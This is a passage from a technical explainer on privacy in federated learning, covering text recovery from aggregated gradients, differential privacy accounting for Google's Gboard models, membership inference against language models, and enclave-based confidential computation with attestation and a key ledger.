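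- Most of the texts were very short. When the researchers allowed emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong.

Larger aggregates still give protection. Recovery fell to about 40% with 512 sentences, whether from more clients or larger batches, and approached zero in the largest tests, which had up to 65,536 tokens. A round in which 500 phones each train on 200 tokens would have 100,000 tokens, more than in any of these tests. A few law firms fine-tuning a model on short documents therefore have more reason to worry than phone keyboard users.

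### Could the server do the same?

Shrikanth and colleagues tested only a client as the attacker, but the server has almost everything the attack requires. It has the weights it sent, and secure aggregation gives it the sum. Unlike a client, it has no update of its own to subtract, so the sum it attacks would include one more client's data.

The client recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average before changing the weights. In the first round, this rescaling removes most of the information about the entries' relative sizes. FedAdam would not hide anything from the server, because the server would see the sum before the rescaling.

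Li and Li's attack on large batches also suggests that a passive server could recover text from a sum, because under FedSGD the average gradient of 128 reviews is the same whether one client holds them all or 128 clients hold one each. However, when Shrikanth and colleagues reimplemented the attack, it recovered no complete sentences.

In secure aggregation, clients have to round their updates to whole numbers before masking them. Coarse rounding might disturb the gradients enough to stop the attack, but the experiments did not test this.

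A sentence recovered from a sum is not labeled with its sender's name, but the text sometimes identifies the sender. In a set of company emails, for example, the attack found names, telephone numbers and a home address.

### How much protection a larger group gives

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated a limit on how much a sum can reveal to an honest-but-curious server. They measure the leak by mutual information, which is the amount that seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For one round of FedSGD with $N$ clients and batches of $B$ examples, the leak about one client's update is at most

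$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so going from 20 clients to 100 cuts the limit to about a fifth. In the paper's experiments on small photographs, the estimated leak fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch once there were 20 clients.

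This supports setting a minimum group size, but 5% of a batch can include the fact a person most wants to hide. The leak also grows with the number of rounds. The formula assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover someone whose messages are unlike everyone else's. A minimum size only helps if the other clients are real and the server has not suppressed their updates.

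### What noise adds

Noise is the only one of these defenses that applies to every attack, because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. In Shrikanth and colleagues' main test, every level of noise they tried reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero, while limiting the size of the gradients made no difference. That result may not hold against future attacks, since TIGER recovered text at noise levels that had stopped DAGER.

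Shared noise also gives some protection against gradient suppression. The clients whose gradients are suppressed are real, so each still adds its share of the noise, and the target's update reaches the server with the full amount. But anything the server can still read must have come from the target, whereas without the attack it could have come from any client.

If the operator invents all the other clients in a sum, only the target's own noise protects its update. A client that trusts nobody would therefore have to add all the noise needed itself. If 100 clients all did so, the noise in their sum would have about 100 times the intended variance, or ten times the standard deviation, and the model would learn much less from the round.

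## Adding noise so that outputs reveal little about any person

Noise protects people only if there is enough of it, and engineers use differential privacy to work out how much they need. This definition compares two training runs that are identical except that one lacks a particular person's data. If both runs are almost equally likely to produce any given model, someone who sees the model can't tell much about whether that person took part.

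Let $M$ be a training procedure that makes some random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 2,981 when ε is 8, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The δ allows for rare outcomes whose probability ratio exceeds this factor. Google sets δ to $10^{-10}$ for the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard.

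The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Many systems protect a single record, such as one message, which does little for someone who typed their address in 200 messages, because the limits on what each message can reveal add up. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) describe the unit that Gboard protects as everything on one device. This covers everybody who shares a tablet, but a person who trains the model from both a phone and a tablet may have about twice the stated ε.

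### Clipping, adding noise and keeping count

A round of differentially private federated averaging adds two steps to the ordinary method:

1. Each client computes its update $\Delta$ and clips it, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit $\zeta$:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\zeta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

2. The server adds up the clipped updates.
3. It adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma\zeta$ to every entry of the sum. The number $\sigma$ is called the noise multiplier.
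4. It divides by the number of clients and changes the weights as usual.

Clipping to a maximum length of 5 scales the update $(6, 8)$, whose length is 10, down to $(3, 4)$. Without clipping, one client's unusually large update could shift the sum by more than the noise can hide.

Someone has to keep count of the privacy loss, because a client that takes part repeatedly gives an attacker several noisy looks at its data. Engineers often count in a unit called $\rho$, from a variant known as zero-concentrated differential privacy, because values of $\rho$ simply add up. If the server draws fresh noise each round, every participation costs $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. The total converts to ε by

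$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With a noise multiplier of 7 and δ at $10^{-10}$, a client that takes part once has a $\rho$ of 0.010 and an ε of 0.98. If it takes part four times, $\rho$ rises to 0.041 and ε to 1.98.

The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the model, even if they combine it with other data. But it covers only what the model reveals about people, and the noise is not designed to stop someone from copying the weights through queries.

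### What ε means for membership inference

The true-positive rate (TPR) of a membership inference attack is the share of real members it labels correctly, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Taking $S$ to be all the outputs that would make the attacker answer "member", the definition gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

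| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.055% |
| 8 | No limit | 3.0% |

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the right-hand side is nearly 3,000%, so the inequality doesn't restrict the attacker. It still restricts attackers who can tolerate very few false positives, and many are in that position. For example, someone looking for 1,000 participants among a million people would wrongly identify 9,990 others as participants at a rate of 1%.

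A single ε also makes Gaussian noise look weaker than it is. With this noise, the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres lie at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations apart, so

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \sqrt{2\rho}\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. One Gboard model has an ε of 8.19 and a $\rho$ of 0.749. At 1% false positives, the first inequality gives no limit for this model, while the second limits the attacker to 14% of members.

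Both limits apply even to an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees the model after every round. Real attackers usually know less. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, cite research suggesting that models trained this way may be more private in practice than their guarantees imply.

### Can other clients' updates serve as the noise?

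Secure aggregation already hides each update in a sum of many others. If those other updates vary unpredictably, they might work as noise without reducing the model's accuracy. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* and found that the other updates hide very little.

Suppose each of 100 clients sends either +1 or −1, and the server sees only the total. The sum of the other 99 values has a standard deviation of about 10, while one client switching its value changes the total by only 2. A server that guesses one client's value from the total is right about 54% of the time.

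Now let each client send 10,000 such numbers, and suppose the server wants to know which of two opposite lists a client sent. Each entry gives a slight hint, and the server can combine them all. The two possibilities are now about 20 standard deviations apart, so the server is practically never wrong. For $n$ other clients and a model with $d$ weights, Ngo and colleagues show that the distance between the two most distinguishable updates is, under simplifying assumptions, at least

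$$2\sqrt{d/n}$$

Hiding an update this way would therefore take far more clients than weights, but in practice there are far fewer. Gboard models, for example, have about 6.4 million weights, and a typical round has 6,500 devices. Splitting the model into small pieces and aggregating them separately doesn't help, because the privacy losses from the pieces add up.

The researchers tested an honest-but-curious server on two very small models. One had 210 weights and classified people from census records, and the other had 7,850 and recognised handwritten digits. Each round had between 60 and 90 clients. The server simulated 25,000 updates to learn how they vary, then tried to identify which of two known updates a client had sent. Its false-positive and false-negative rates could both be as low as 0.5% on the census data, and they were lower on the digits. At an ε of 7, δ was above 0.1, a billion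 times the value Google uses. The true ε may be higher, because 5,000 trials cannot demonstrate an ε much above 7.

The test favours the attacker because the server knew that the client had sent one of two updates, and the researchers chose the easiest pair to distinguish out of thousands. But the server saw only the first round of training, and would have learned more from later ones.

This is compatible with the result of Elkordy and colleagues, even though their limit on the information a sum reveals falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of clients. If the gradients of the digit model varied in every direction, one term of that limit alone would allow 63 bits to leak about a client's update in a round of 90 clients. Telling two updates apart takes only one bit, and this term would not fall below one bit until the round had about 5,700 clients. Their measure is also an average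 over typical updates, whereas differential privacy has to hold for the person whose update stands out most.

### Who adds the noise

The noise can come from each device, all the devices together, or the server. Suppose a round has 6,500 clients and a given level of protection needs noise with standard deviation $\sigma\zeta$.

| Method | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Whom the user has to trust |
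|---|---|---|---|
| Local | $\sigma\zeta$ | $81\,\sigma\zeta$ | Only the software on their own device |
| Distributed | $\sigma\zeta/81$ | $\sigma\zeta$ | The secure aggregation protocol, and enough other clients to add their shares |
| Central | None | $\sigma\zeta$ | The server operator |

With local noise, every update is safe before it leaves the phone, but the average is 81 times as noisy as with central noise (81 is the square root of 6,500). Matching the accuracy of central noise would take about 42 million clients in every round, more than twice the estimated 16.6 million devices available to train Gboard's Brazilian Portuguese model.

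Distributed noise is nearly as accurate as central noise, but clients must add slightly more of it in case some fail to add their share. If a third of them might drop out or reveal their noise to the server, each client adds 1.5 times its share of the variance to compensate, which makes the noise in the sum up to 22% larger. In a Sybil attack, however, the target is left with only 1/81 of the intended noise.

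Central noise is the simplest method. But even with secure aggregation, the operator sees each sum before adding the noise and could add less than it promised, or none.

### Noise that partly cancels later

The noise in the finished model matters more than the noise in any single round. In the simplest kind of training, the weights after $t$ rounds equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates. If the server adds independent noise each round, the noise in that sum grows with $\sqrt{t}$, so after 2,000 rounds it is about 45 times as large as after one round.

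Older methods made up for this by choosing clients at random. Uncertainty about whether a client took part in a given round protects it, so the server can add less noise. But phones are available only some of the time, so the server can't sample them evenly. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), an algorithm that doesn't need random sampling.

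DP-FTRL correlates the noise between rounds, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. If the server added independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each of two rounds, the noise in the running total would have standard deviation 1 after the first round and 1.41 after the second. If the server instead draws $z_1$ and $z_2$ but adds $z_1$ in the first round and $z_2 - \tfrac12 z_1$ in the second, half of $z_1$ cancels, leaving $\tfrac12 z_1 + z_2$ in the total.

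Reusing $z_1$ gives an attacker some extra information, so the server has to make both draws 12% larger to keep the same guarantee. The noise in the total is then 1.12 after the first round and 1.25 after the second. This makes the first version of the model slightly worse but improves the second, which is the one people will use.

The benefit grows with the number of rounds. An early version of DP-FTRL, called tree aggregation, adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and builds each running total from a few blocks. For a client that takes part once, the noise in the total stays at or below about 11 throughout 2,000 rounds instead of reaching 45. McMahan, Xu and Zhang's newer version keeps a few fading records of past noise (four in production) and subtracts a weighted mix of them from each new draw of noise.

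They compared the versions on predicting the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions. At ε = 8, the newer version with three records was right 24.87% of the time, compared with 24.47% for tree aggregation. At ε = 2, the figures were 23.13% and 22.54%. Reducing ε from 8 to 2 lowered the newer version's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

Correlated noise is harder to combine with distributed noise, because canceling part of an earlier draw requires a record of that draw, and the phones that supplied it may no longer be available. In 2024, Xu and Zhang described a distributed version of DP-FTRL as work in progress.

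### The guarantees of Google's keyboard

In 2022, Gboard's Spanish model for Spain became the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal differential privacy guarantee, with an ε of 8.9. By February 2024, Google had more than 30 such models, with ε values from 0.994 to 13.69. Xu and Zhang call an ε of 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong. To get ε below 1, Google used more than 12,000 devices per round instead of the usual 6,500, and let each device take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

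McMahan, Xu and Zhang report the privacy guarantees of several later models. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for Gaussian noise to their values of $\rho$.

| Model | $\rho$ | ε at δ = $10^{-10}$ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.022 | 1.23 | 1.7% |
| Indonesian | 0.099 | 2.74 | 3.0% |
| Spanish, Spain | 0.202 | 4.00 | 4.5% |
| English | 0.29 | 4.84 | 5.9% |
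| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.749 | 8.19 | 14% |
| Spanish, Mexico | 1.39 | 11.58 | 25% |

Population size explains much of the difference between the two Portuguese models. Portugal had only about 830,000 devices, so devices had to take part up to six times in 320 rounds. People who use a less common language or live in a small country may therefore get weaker protection, even when the company and algorithm are the same.

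By May 2025, Google had replaced every Gboard language model that it had trained on user data without differential privacy. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the system as central differential privacy with a trusted server, so the system's privacy guarantees did not protect users from Google itself. They also did not cover leakage from trial runs to choose the training settings or from the use of test results to pick the final version.

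*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures. Its English model has a $\rho$ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in production when calculated for the same type of noise. These correspond to an ε of about 4.1 and 7.5. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members could identify at most 4.7% of members with the new model and 12% with the old one. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

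Most of the gain came from better scheduling. The older system had to use whichever phones were available, so over 5,000 rounds of training one phone could take part eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new system collects encrypted data from the phones first and trains on it later, inside enclaves that let outsiders check which program adds the noise. It could limit each phone to taking part three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For a $\rho$ of 0.232, it needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the older system would have needed 9.54.

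All of these models are small. According to *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), production systems that train on phones with differential privacy are reliable only up to about 10 million weights, and the new system has not yet trained anything larger. Larger models are harder to train because phones have limited memory and bandwidth, and also because of the noise. Each weight gets its own noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping holds the updates to the same maximum length.

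### Attacks on finished models

Most large language models are trained without differential privacy, so nothing formally limits membership inference against them. Researchers dispute how well the attacks work, because many of the tests were flawed. They usually score an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

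The popular WikiMIA test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on it by recognising recent topics, without learning anything about the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that made no use of a model and still beat the best published attacks on all eight test sets they tried. On WikiMIA, a classifier based only on word counts found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate.

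Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *CheckMIABench* by using a version of a model saved partway through training. Text the model had already seen served as members, and text it had not yet reached served as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data before training, so the two sets should differ only by chance. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none of six known attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

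These attacks take little compute, and a stronger one does better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights each. For every text, they compared the target model's error with the errors of models that had trained on the text and models that had not. When the target had trained on its data only once, as is common for large models, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. In one test, 713 of the 1,000 texts the attack was most confident about were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

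Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack much more effective. Its AUC against one model rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. This matters for companies that fine-tune a model on a small private dataset, since they often make several passes through it.

Finding out that a text was in the training data did not help the researchers extract it. Even for the easiest of the 713 members, an attacker would have to prompt the model about 230,000 times for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens.

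*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion weights. The researchers matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these divides the model's error on a text by the text's compressed size. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two sets, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

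Even this test may slightly overstate how well the attacks work. Shi and colleagues discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, but they couldn't do the same for members, which are part of that data. Wang and colleagues warn that such one-sided filtering makes the two sets differ. Passages that appear all over the web remain only among the members, and a model can easily predict such passages anyway. A word-counting classifier scored 0.50 on the new test, which suggests that the two sets' vocabulary matches but doesn't rule out this difference.

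The quality of the tests also matters to people who want to prove that a company used their data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that this requires showing how often the attack would wrongly indicate that a company had used the data, and that the usual methods can't establish this. It makes exceptions for extracting the data, for watermarked data, and for random canaries, which are made-up texts that the owner picks at random from a large set before publishing. If the owner plants one of 1,000 equally likely canaries, a model that wasn't trained on the data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting that one best.

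## Enclaves that process updates out of the operator's sight

Adding the noise on the server keeps models accurate but requires users to trust the operator. Enclaves reduce this need for trust. They are hardware-isolated areas of memory that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, a phone can check which program is running in the enclave and then encrypt its update so that only that program can decrypt it.

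### Memory the administrator cannot read

A cloud company usually runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. Each works like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called the hypervisor starts them and assigns them memory. The hypervisor can normally read all of this memory, so the company's administrators can too.

The processor encrypts an enclave's data when writing it to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so the data is unencrypted only inside the processor. The key stays in the hardware, where software cannot read it. AMD (2020) explains in a white paper on SEV-SNP that a hypervisor that reads a protected virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted bytes.

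Encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from overwriting memory with junk or with an older copy of the encrypted data. AMD's chips therefore record who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and let only the owner write to it. This is meant to ensure that a protected machine either reads back the value it last wrote or gets an error. The operator can still switch the machine off, so an enclave doesn't guarantee that a computation will finish.

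### Proving which program is running

Unreadable memory is of little use if the operator can load a program that copies every update to a disk. Remote attestation lets a client find out what the operator has loaded:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software before it starts. This hash is called the measurement, and any change to the software changes it.
2. The program generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
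3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key.
4. The client checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker through a chain of certificates, and that the measurement belongs to a program it accepts. Only then does it encrypt its data with the public key.

The report has to cover the public key as well as the program. Otherwise the operator could start the approved program and send its genuine report to the client with the operator's own key.

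In Google's systems, the hardware measures only a small startup program. That program measures the next layer of software before starting it, and so on up to the application. Eichner and colleagues say the startup program is short enough for one expert to review completely.

A measurement identifies a program without showing that it is safe. Attestation will succeed even if the approved program has a bug that leaks updates.

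The main enclave technologies differ in how much they protect and in what signs the attestation report. Intel's older SGX covers part of an application, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX cover a whole virtual machine, as *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes. In *Intel TDX Demystified*, Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) explain that TDX depends on an Intel-signed software module and still uses SGX for attestation.

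| | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Part of one application | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
| What enforces the protection | The processor | The processor and a separate security processor on the same chip | The processor and a software module signed by Intel |
| What signs the report | A special SGX enclave | The security processor | A special SGX enclave |

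Protecting a whole virtual machine lets developers run existing software with few changes, but users then also have to trust the operating system inside it. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists SEV-SNP and TDX as available on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so a company can rent machines with this protection instead of buying them.

### One upload from start to finish

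In Confidential Federated Computations, which Google published in 2024 and revised in 2025, the phone checks the attestation of only one long-running enclave, called the ledger. The ledger holds the keys that unlock the uploads and checks the other enclaves on the phone's behalf. If the phone instead checked an averaging enclave itself and sent its update there, that enclave would have to be running while the phone was online, and a large job needs many enclaves.

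Suppose a phone has an update for a keyboard model, and the operator wants a noisy sum of many such updates.

1. The phone downloads the ledger's attestation report, its public key and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the upload, their order, their privacy settings and how many times each may use the data. One example policy allows a first program to select data and a second to compute a noisy sum with an ε of at most 1. Each may read its input once.
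2. The phone checks the report and the policy, and uploads nothing if either is unacceptable.
3. It encrypts the update with a random one-time key and wraps that key with the ledger's public key. The wrapping also depends on the policy, so nobody can substitute a different policy later. The phone then uploads everything to ordinary storage that the operator controls.
4. The operator starts the processing programs in enclaves, perhaps days later. Each program sends the ledger its own attestation report and the wrapped keys for the uploads it wants to read.
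5. The ledger compares the report with each upload's policy and checks that the upload has uses left. If so, it records the new use and gives the program the one-time key over an encrypted channel.
6. The program decrypts the updates and processes them, encrypting any intermediate result before passing it to the next enclave. The last program adds the noise and releases the sum, which is the only result the operator can read.

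Nobody needs to trust the software that starts the enclaves and moves files between them, because it handles only encrypted data and can't read the uploads, though it can lose them. The ledger unwraps only short keys, so its workload doesn't grow with the size of the updates.

### Why the ledger counts

Take the three clients who hold 5, 7 and 9, and suppose the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to their sum. A single result says little about the true sum, 21. But if the operator could run the program $k$ times with fresh noise, the noise in the average result would have a standard deviation of only

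$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{k}}$$

After 10,000 runs this is 0.1, and the operator can simply round the average to 21.

Reusing the same noise in every run would prevent the averaging but allow another attack. If the noise is 4, the operator gets a total of 25 for all three clients and 16 for the first two. Subtracting 16 from 25 cancels the noise and leaves client 3's value, 9. The operator could also submit 1,000 copies of client 3's upload as if they came from different people. The sum would be about 9,000, so noise of 10 would barely hide client 3's value.

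A policy that allows each upload to be used only once stops all of these attacks, because the ledger will not release the keys a second time. The operator can't get around this by restarting the ledger to clear its record, since that would also erase the private keys, which are in the same memory. A crash would erase both too, so the production system keeps copies of the ledger in several enclaves that must agree on every change. This is also meant to stop an operator from restoring an older state with lower counts.

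Long training runs need a more flexible rule, because machines fail. Daly and colleagues, describing Google's 2026 system for training inside enclaves, give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and saves its encrypted state after each round. If it crashes in round 206, a new enclave may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. Resuming from an earlier state would release the model for round 200 again with different noise.

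Every output needs noise, including ones that look harmless. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that counts how many people belong to each category. The program must first limit how many categories one person can count towards, and it sets this limit near the 83rd percentile of a sample.

Suppose the operator wants to know whether Alice belongs only to the category "normal" or also to "embarrassing". It mixes her encrypted upload with those of 82 invented people who each belong to one category and 17 who each belong to two. Alice is then always 83rd when people are sorted by number of categories, so the exact percentile would be 1 if she is only in "normal" and 2 if she is also in "embarrassing". Google's program therefore adds noise to the percentile too.

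### Erasing data by deleting keys

Each of the ledger's key pairs has an expiry time, after which the ledger deletes the private key and every upload wrapped with that pair becomes unreadable. Keys for intermediate results expire no later than the keys for the uploads they came from, so the results can't stay readable longer than the uploads. The ledger can then also delete its record of past uses, since no readable data is left to protect.

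The weak point is that an enclave has no reliable clock and gets the time from a machine the operator controls. Phones partly guard against this by rejecting keys that have expired or are not yet valid, so an operator whose clock is badly wrong receives no new uploads. But an operator who has already collected the data could then slow the clock to keep the old keys from expiring.

Cheu and colleagues therefore promise deletion only on a best-effort basis. The use counts give firmer protection, because an upload with no uses left stays locked whatever the clock shows. In the 2025 design, users also couldn't delete an upload early, because the ledger would have had to confirm that the request came from the phone that sent the data, and it couldn't identify that phone.

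Key expiry also limits how long training can take. If keys last 30 days and the operator spends six days collecting uploads, the training program has 24 days to produce its results.

### What this stops that secure aggregation does not

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but a malicious operator can choose whose updates go into a sum and what else is added to them. The ledger and the attested programs restrict what the operator can do with the results.

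| What the operator tries | Secure aggregation alone | Enclaves with a ledger and verified noise |
|---|---|---|
| Surround one client with invented ones | Reveals the client's exact update | Reveals the update only with the full noise added |
| Send altered weights that silence the other clients | Reveals the target's update unless clients detect the change | Reveals the update only with the full noise added |
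| Process the same uploads again with one client missing | Needs the clients to take part again | The ledger refuses the keys |
| Leave out noise that the server promised to add | Works, and users cannot tell | The phone's policy does not allow the altered program |

The difference is largest for Sybil attacks. When clients share the work of adding noise, a client surrounded by fake ones is protected only by its own small share of the noise. An enclave adds all the noise itself, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the other clients being real.

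Unlike the server in secure aggregation, an enclave holds individual updates in readable form, so its users have to trust the hardware. A dishonest chip maker could certify a fake enclave whose memory the operator can read. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator are independent and do not work together. Their threat model also excludes physical attacks, timing attacks, and attacks that infer secrets from patterns of memory access.

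Users also depend on the published code, some of which comes from Intel in the case of TDX. Cheng and colleagues point out that anyone can read the source of Intel's module, but customers have to trust that the version Intel signs matches the published source.

Some of the operator's own code can stay secret without weakening the differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee limits the effect of any change to one person's data, so a secret program may transform that data in any way before the public program clips it and adds noise. But the secret program must process each person's data separately and keep no information from one person to the next. Otherwise it could copy one person's data into a thousand other people's entries, and the noise would be far too small to hide that data.

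Finally, a policy could pass every cryptographic check and still protect users poorly, for example by allowing an ε of 100. Phones accept policies that the service provider has signed, so someone other than the provider has to read them and decide whether they protect anyone.

### When the operator also writes the app

Google runs the server and also writes Gboard, which handles everything people type with it before the text is encrypted. An altered Gboard could send a second copy of the text to another server, or accept a ledger that leaks its keys. The server's attestation reports would not reveal either change, because they describe only the server's software.

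Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attest the phone's side in the same way. Enclaves are not widely available on phones, and the code that checks the ledger has to fit into existing apps, which may be proprietary or impossible for outsiders to rebuild exactly. Google partly addresses this problem in three ways.

Google publishes the code that checks the ledger and encrypts the data on the phone. Researchers can look for mistakes in it, but they can't tell from it whether the app on a particular phone contains the same version, or what the rest of the app does.

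Google's enclave programs have reproducible builds, so anyone who compiles the source code should get the same file as Google and can compare its hash with the attested measurement. A match links the running server to code that people can read. Outsiders cannot do the same for an app whose full source is secret. They can take the installed app apart, but Daly and colleagues say that even checking whether it applies secure aggregation as claimed takes substantial effort.

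A transparency log is a public list that can be added to, but whose entries can't be secretly changed or removed. Google uses one called Rekor, run by an independent non-profit. Before uploading, a phone requires proof that the log contains the ledger's software and the access policy. Google therefore can't show one person a special policy without also showing it to everyone who watches the log.

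The log makes a bad policy visible but does not prevent Google from using it before anyone notices. The entries that Eichner and colleagues describe also cover only the server's programs and policies, not the app, and an altered app could skip the check. The design would let phones require a second signature from an independent auditor, but the production system did not use this option in March 2025. Even if it had, an auditor of the server's programs could not prevent an altered app from skipping the check.

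This objection applies equally to secure aggregation and to noise added on the phone, because the app carries those out too. A company willing to ship a dishonest keyboard app doesn't need to attack its own enclaves. Enclaves can still protect data that an honest app has already uploaded, for instance from a curious employee, an intruder or a later change of management. A researcher might also discover a dishonest app, since every phone that installs it has a copy, whereas someone who copies readable data on a server may leave no evidence outside the company.

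### New words and voice recordings

Meta's Papaya system used SGX enclaves for federated learning before Google did. Phones hid their updates with random masks and sent the enclave the encrypted seeds of those masks. However, Eichner and colleagues note that outsiders could not verify what the servers ran.

Google first used its own design to find new words for Gboard. Phones record words missing from the keyboard's dictionary, encrypt them and upload them. Programs in SEV-SNP enclaves limit how many words each phone can contribute, count the words, add noise to the counts and release only words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. A private word that one person types often should therefore stay hidden.

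*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. The old method added noise on each phone and guaranteed an ε of 10 per device per day against a server that looked at the uploads. The new system has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ in the definition of differential privacy is therefore 3 for a week of data, compared with about 22,000 for one day under the old method.

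In October 2025, Google announced a similar system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. Users who have agreed to help improve the app upload some of their transcripts in encrypted form. An enclave runs Gemma 3, an open language model with 4 billion weights, to sort the transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. Google receives only noisy totals for each topic.

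Developers can change the question they ask the model without weakening the guarantee. Even if they asked whether a transcript mentioned a particular person's phone number, the noise would hide a single "yes". The program also resets the model after every upload, so one person's words cannot affect the answer for another.

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a guarantee with an ε of 1 for each user, but Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions match only if each phone uploads once in the period that the guarantee covers, so somebody who uploads ten times would have weaker protection.

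All of this runs on ordinary processors. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that one job handles up to about 100,000 inputs, and that speed and memory limits make it difficult to run models with more than 20 billion weights. Google plans to use graphics processors and its own AI chips with similar protections.

### Training inside the enclave

In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced the enclave system for training Gboard's language models. Phones now encrypt the training data and upload it once, instead of computing updates for these models.

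The access policy contains the complete Python training program, so the program becomes public when Google logs the policy. One main enclave runs the program and shares the work with other enclaves after checking their attestation reports. The experiments used as few as 14 machines. The operator can see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain.

Uploading data is much less work for a phone than training, so many more phones can contribute. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million devices were available to the older system over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave a task to 20.5 million of the others, and the remaining 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The enclave system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

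Outsiders can check the privacy guarantee only as far as the policy specifies it. An example policy in the paper caps the privacy loss $\rho$ at 0.58, while the English model that Google tested on users had a $\rho$ of 0.215. Under such a policy, outsiders could use the published program to confirm only the weaker limit of 0.58.

The change also makes a breach more serious. An attacker who breaks into one of the new enclaves can read the text directly, whereas an attacker who got hold of a phone's upload in the older system would have only an update and would need gradient inversion to recover any text.

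## How enclaves fail, and what a second layer adds

An enclave hides updates from the operator only if the operator can't bypass the hardware's protections. Most known attacks need physical access to the server or control of its operating system, and a company that runs its own data centre has both. Some attacks expose data on one machine. Others are worse because they let an attacker forge attestation reports, and clients then send their data to a fake enclave.

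### Recognising values without decrypting them

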